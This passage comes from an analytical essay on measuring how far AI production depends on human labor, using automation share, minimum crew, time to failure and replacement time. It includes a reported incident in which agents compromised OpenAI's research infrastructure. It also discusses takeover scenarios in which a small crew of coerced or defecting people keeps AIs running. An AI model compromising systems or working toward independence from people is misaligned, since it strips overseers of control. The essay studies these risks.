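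Cotra's forecast depends on companies automating the software and physical parts of the stack at the same time, and on large increases in AI's general intelligence. She also sees a route that wouldn't need millions of robots, in which a superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way, but that it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build airplanes that outdo birds in some ways but are nowhere near building a bird.

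Neither Cotra nor Lee derived a forecast from an automation share, and a stack with 95 percent of its tasks automated in 2032 would be consistent with both forecasts. It would fit Cotra's better if general-purpose robots had spread from one kind of work to another, and Lee's better if each task had its own specialized machine and people carried the parts between machines.

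## Which measurements would show how close independence is

An AI production stack with 95 percent of its tasks automated could be a few weeks away from running without people, or decades away. Four imagined economies show why the usual measures can't distinguish these cases.

In economy A, machines do 95 percent of the tasks, labor accounts for half of all costs, and nothing runs without people. Economy B is the same except that labor accounts for only 5 percent of costs. In economy C, machines do 60 percent of the tasks and people do the rest, such as nursing and live music, none of which the AI production stack needs. In economy D, machines do 95 percent of the tasks, and people do the rest only because their labor is cheap. If everyone in D stopped working, machines could take over their tasks within four weeks.

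To fill in the other figures, suppose labor makes up half of costs in C and 5 percent in D. Suppose also that computing in A, B and D uses labor in the same proportion as everything else, and that D produces no computing until the machines take over.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Economies with the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 95% | 95% | 60% | 95% | A, B and D |
| Labor's share of cost | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% | A and C; B and D |
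| Labor embodied in $1 of computing | 50¢ | 5¢ | 0¢ | 5¢ | B and D |
| Computing lost in a year without people | 100% | 100% | 0% | 8% | A and B |

The share of tasks automated is lowest in C, the only one of the four where AI could carry on without a pause.

Labor's share of cost is ten times as high in A as in B, although both depend on people completely. In the earlier production formula with σ at 0.5, A and B differ only in machines per worker, with 361 in A and 19 in B. If A lost most of its machines, labor's share would fall from 50 to 5 percent, and someone tracking that figure might report great progress toward independence.

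Embodied labor does better because it identifies C by counting only the work that goes into computing. But it gives the same figure for B and D, and their difference matters most. Losing everyone would end AI in B but interrupt it for a month in D. A software update that let existing robots do the last tasks could turn B into D without changing any of the first three rows.

### How many people AI needs

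One way to tell B from D is to estimate the minimum crew, the smallest number of people, with the right skills and in the right places, that keeps a system running. An auditor could visit a chip factory, list every post, and ask what would stop, and when, if nobody filled it. The factory could check the answers by sending people home in stages. Suppose a site employs 60 people, and the test shows that only three posts need someone around the clock. At 1,800 working hours per person a year, filling them takes 15 people. The other 45 might be building an extension or dealing with customers.

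The size of a crew means little without a breakdown by skill, since 15 people who can follow instructions through an earpiece are very different from 15 engineers with ten years' training. The total can also understate how many people are needed. A site may pass the test only because its suppliers' staff are still working, and a crew that copes in an ordinary month could be overwhelmed when many sites need help at once, as Waymo's remote staff were during the San Francisco power outage.

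In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra called for a detailed map of the whole AI production stack. It would show how many bodies, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AIs, and how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She would track these numbers over time. She guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people.

How many people could die without affecting the AIs depends on who dies. Suppose AI needs 1,000 specialist teams of ten people, and each team can manage with eight. If 5 percent of people died at random, about a dozen teams would fall below eight, and if every team is essential, production would stop. But if AI needs 40 million people in all, the other 99.5 percent of humanity could disappear with no direct effect on it. Deciding whether the 40 million should include the farmers who feed the specialists raises the same boundary problem as embodied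 labor.

Cotra cares whether AIs need a million people or a thousand because the difference matters for AI takeover. If they need only thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep them going. If an AI needs only a thousand skilled workers, that also greatly weakens AI Impacts' argument that it would have to win over such workers in many countries.

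Lee doubts that thousands could be enough, because so many tasks need someone on the spot. He isn't sure whether the right number is in the millions or the hundreds of millions. He also argues that if AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could instead use humanoid robots, even ones that broke down every week, and keep repairing or replacing them. If so, the minimum crew might fall from millions to zero and spend little time in the thousands, the range that worries Cotra, which would leave little time to react. But this argument works only if the last thousand people are needed for physical labor, because more robots won't replace people who supply knowledge that no machine has.

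### Maps of the stack so far

At least three maps of the AI supply chain appeared in 2026, but none of them counts people.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 9,700 organizations linked by supplies, investments, partnerships and other business relationships. The researchers started from 36 model developers, ran web searches for each month since November 2022, and used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. Coverage is densest around the big model developers, so the network is probably thin for mines and power plants, where much of the physical work happens.

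Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an online atlas, is closer to what Cotra wants because it traces materials through the supply chain. It divides the chain into 109 stages, from quartz mines to chatbots, with 213 links between them and 394 locations. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Each stage's record lists its location, a description, sources and a confidence rating, but not the number of workers or how much of their work could be done by machines.

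Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure how concentrated each layer of the stack is. The index is 10,000 times the sum of the squared market shares, so dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same figure.

| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 firms |
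| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 firms |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 firms |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | about 10,000 | 1 firm |
| Gallium production | 9,804 | 1 country |

The table shows how few organizations or governments could cut off an input, not how many people it takes to make it. ASML is the only firm in its layer and has 44,000 employees. A market shared equally by a hundred firms would score only 100, even if each firm needed just two people.

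Gallium is also a real example of a cheap but essential input. Akimitsu notes that it makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, so even a large price rise barely matters, but manufacturers can't make some chips without it.

Adding crew estimates to one of these maps seems feasible. If two auditors spent a month at each of Globaia's 394 locations, the work would take about 66 person-years. Some of those locations are headquarters and research offices, which may matter less. But a power grid has far more sites than the atlas could list, so auditors would have to sample. They would also need companies to let them in.

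### How long the stack would keep working

Time to failure is how long a system keeps working after people stop contributing. If a system has several essential parts, it lasts until the first one fails. Suppose a data center has fuel for two weeks, cooling that needs a technician every three months, and chips that last six years. Without people, it would run for two weeks. Automating the cooling maintenance wouldn't change that. Automating the fuel deliveries would extend it to three months, and automating both would extend it to six years. Time to failure can therefore stay the same through years of progress and then rise suddenly.

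A company could measure how close a site is to independence by keeping everyone out and recording when someone had to go back in. Such tests can be too short. If 100 data centers each ran for a month without help, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent a month, at the 95 percent confidence limit. At that rate, each site would have about a 31 percent chance of failing within a year.

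Testing more sites in the same month would make the estimate more precise for ordinary faults, but not for disasters that hit many sites at once. Planned Obsolescence mentions geomagnetic storms, disturbances caused by the sun that can damage power grids, as one danger that self-sufficient AI might have to prepare for. A test during a month without such a storm would not show how the stack would cope with one.

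Records of strikes and lockouts cover longer periods and real losses of staff, but they tend to make systems look more robust than they are, because managers often do the strikers' jobs, customers stock up beforehand, and suppliers keep delivering. The lockdowns of 2020 spared essential industries, so they mostly provide evidence about workers the stack could do without for a while.

A long time to failure can also come from stockpiles. A data center with a ten-year supply of fuel and spare parts, and robots to install the parts, could run for years without human labor and still be unable to make chips.

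Public data are scarce. AI Impacts' estimate of how long chips last covers one component and assumes that the power stays on. Published tests of whole power plants or chip factories running without any people, either on site or remote, are hard to find.

### What machines have done without help

Demonstrated coverage is the share of essential tasks that machines have done unaided under real conditions. Unlike the automation share, it doesn't depend on who does the work now. In economy D, coverage could be 100 percent if someone had tested the machines on the tasks that people do more cheaply. In economy B, it can't exceed 95 percent.

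The closest thing to the necessary task list for AI research is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The official O\*NET entry for computer research scientists has 15 tasks, most of them very broad. Epoch AI's list has more than 60, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Epoch AI split a task when AI seemed likely to automate two parts of it at very different times.

Epoch AI rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects mistakes and approves the result. At level 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Only level 5 comes close to demonstrated coverage, and even there, the little human involvement that remains could be essential. The ratings are judgments rather than test results, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective.

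For physical work, auditors could require recordings of machines doing each task many times in a working mine or power plant, with nobody stepping in. Separate demonstrations of each task still wouldn't show that machines could do all the tasks together, passing work from one to the next and dealing with each other's mistakes.

Like the automation share, coverage could reach 99 percent and still leave out a stage as important as chipmaking. A list of the tasks machines haven't yet done would therefore be more useful than the percentage.

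Coverage can also make independence look further away than it is. Epoch AI points out that AIs with other ways to communicate might not need to write memos summarizing their findings, as human researchers do. Future AI systems might even make progress by methods nothing like today's research, and a list of human tasks would then leave out the work that mattered.

### How long it would take to replace the last workers

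Replacement time is how long machines would need to take over from the people who remain. It has to be shorter than the time before anything the machines need during the replacement fails. In economy D, replacement takes four weeks. The machines finish in time if D's power plants have fuel for six weeks, but with fuel for only two weeks they lose power halfway through, and AI in D is as dependent on people as in B.

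Where the robots already exist, a company could run a drill by giving a crew a month off and timing how long the robots take to restore output without help. Where the robots don't exist yet, someone would have to add up the time it takes to build them, install them and get them working.

Current lead times are an uncertain guide to how fast AI could expand without people. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Part of that delay is for approvals, which machines wouldn't need if there were no people. But people also do the building, and machines would have to replace them before AI could expand on its own. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* describes a shortage of the electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians who build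 data centers.

Forecasts of robot production raise a similar problem. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* mostly leaves out robots that help build more robots, because this would matter only once many capable robots were in use. That is reasonable for a forecast of the next few years, but if people were gone, replacing robots would depend entirely on other robots building them.

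Cotra would like to see trend lines for the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoid robots produced. She would also like to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If not, nobody yet knows how to build one, and it is much harder to estimate how long replacing human labor would take. Lee would watch the cost of robots and how easy they are to repair.

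### AI research as a trial case

AI research is a good place to try these measures because labs keep detailed records and much of the work happens on computers.

Automation figures are the easiest to find. For example, OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories of research work, and the agents produced more tokens in every category in August than in January. But token counts don't show whether the agents could have done the work alone.

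Labor's share of cost varies widely between researchers. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, used just over $600 of agent time a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used just over $7,000. In November Udinmwen reported that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. Suppose each researcher costs $5,000 per working day, about the average at Anthropic. Leaving out the computing for experiments, labor then makes up 89 percent of the cost of the median researcher and their agents, 42 percent at the 90th percentile and 18 percent for someone spending $23,000. The lab could easily depend most on the researcher with the largest bill.

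Embodied labor doesn't show how independent research alone is from human labor. Experiments use chips and electricity, which take human labor to produce, so the figure would be above zero even if a lab had no researchers.

No one knows how few people could run OpenAI. A few dozen might be able to set its priorities and choose which results to pursue, or it might take hundreds who know the details. There are counts of AI workers, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has estimated demand for people who develop AI systems from US job postings up to February 2026. But postings don't show how many people a company needs, because it can advertise a job that agents could do or stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

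OpenAI has described one small, unplanned withdrawal of human help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got better at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This is quite good evidence that researchers can manage without them, although the experts who ran them were presumably still available for the hardest problems.

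The main estimate of time to failure is Cotra's guess that research would stop within weeks. OpenAI's records of human intervention also provide some evidence. If half of all four-to-eight-hour tasks need help, in line with those records, and each task's need for help is independent of the others, an agent has about a 0.1 percent chance of completing ten in a row without help. The true chance could be much higher, because people sometimes intervene when they don't have to and agents can go back and fix mistakes. Records of what happened when nobody answered an agent's request would be more informative.

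How long it would take to replace the remaining people depends on what they do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including a list of the actions that AI systems may take with different levels of human approval. If people only approve decisions that agents already make well, a lab could replace them in minutes by changing the permissions. If they choose research directions better than any agent can, replacing them could take years. In 2026 Planned Obsolescence estimated that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years after that.

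Another of Chan and colleagues' metrics comes close to a removal test. It compares people working with AI, people working without it, and AI working alone. Suppose a lab gives three such teams the same amount of computing for three months and asks them to reduce the computing needed to train a model. The mixed team achieves a 10 percent reduction, people alone 4 percent, and agents alone 1 percent. Removing the people reduces progress by 90 percent, and removing the agents reduces it by 60 percent, so AI has passed adequacy in this kind of research but not parity. If the agents alone had achieved 5 percent, they would have passed parity too.

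Chan and colleagues point out that the result would depend on the skill of the people and the choice of project. Three months may also be too short, because the agents would start with code and plans that people had written and might do well until those ran out.

Leaving agents to do research alone could also be dangerous. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A lab could run the trial in an isolated environment, but the results would then be weaker evidence about ordinary research.

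When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers apparently moved to other models, whose added computing offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures showed OpenAI within days where the computing had gone, but not how much research progress it had lost. A trial that removed people would have to measure progress directly.

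Labs already have much of the simpler information. Chan and colleagues consider it relatively easy to report headcounts, how computing is divided between activities, and its share of research spending. OpenAI's November report covers how researchers spend their time and agent use relative to labor costs. No leading lab appears to have published a comparison of all three kinds of team on its own research.

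Labs might not want to publish a comparison between AI alone and mixed teams of humans and AI, whatever it showed. Chan and colleagues note that if the mixed teams did much better, the result could undermine the marketing of AI agents. If AI alone did better, the result could alarm the public about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. They suggest that companies could share the most sensitive figures only with outside auditors or government officials.
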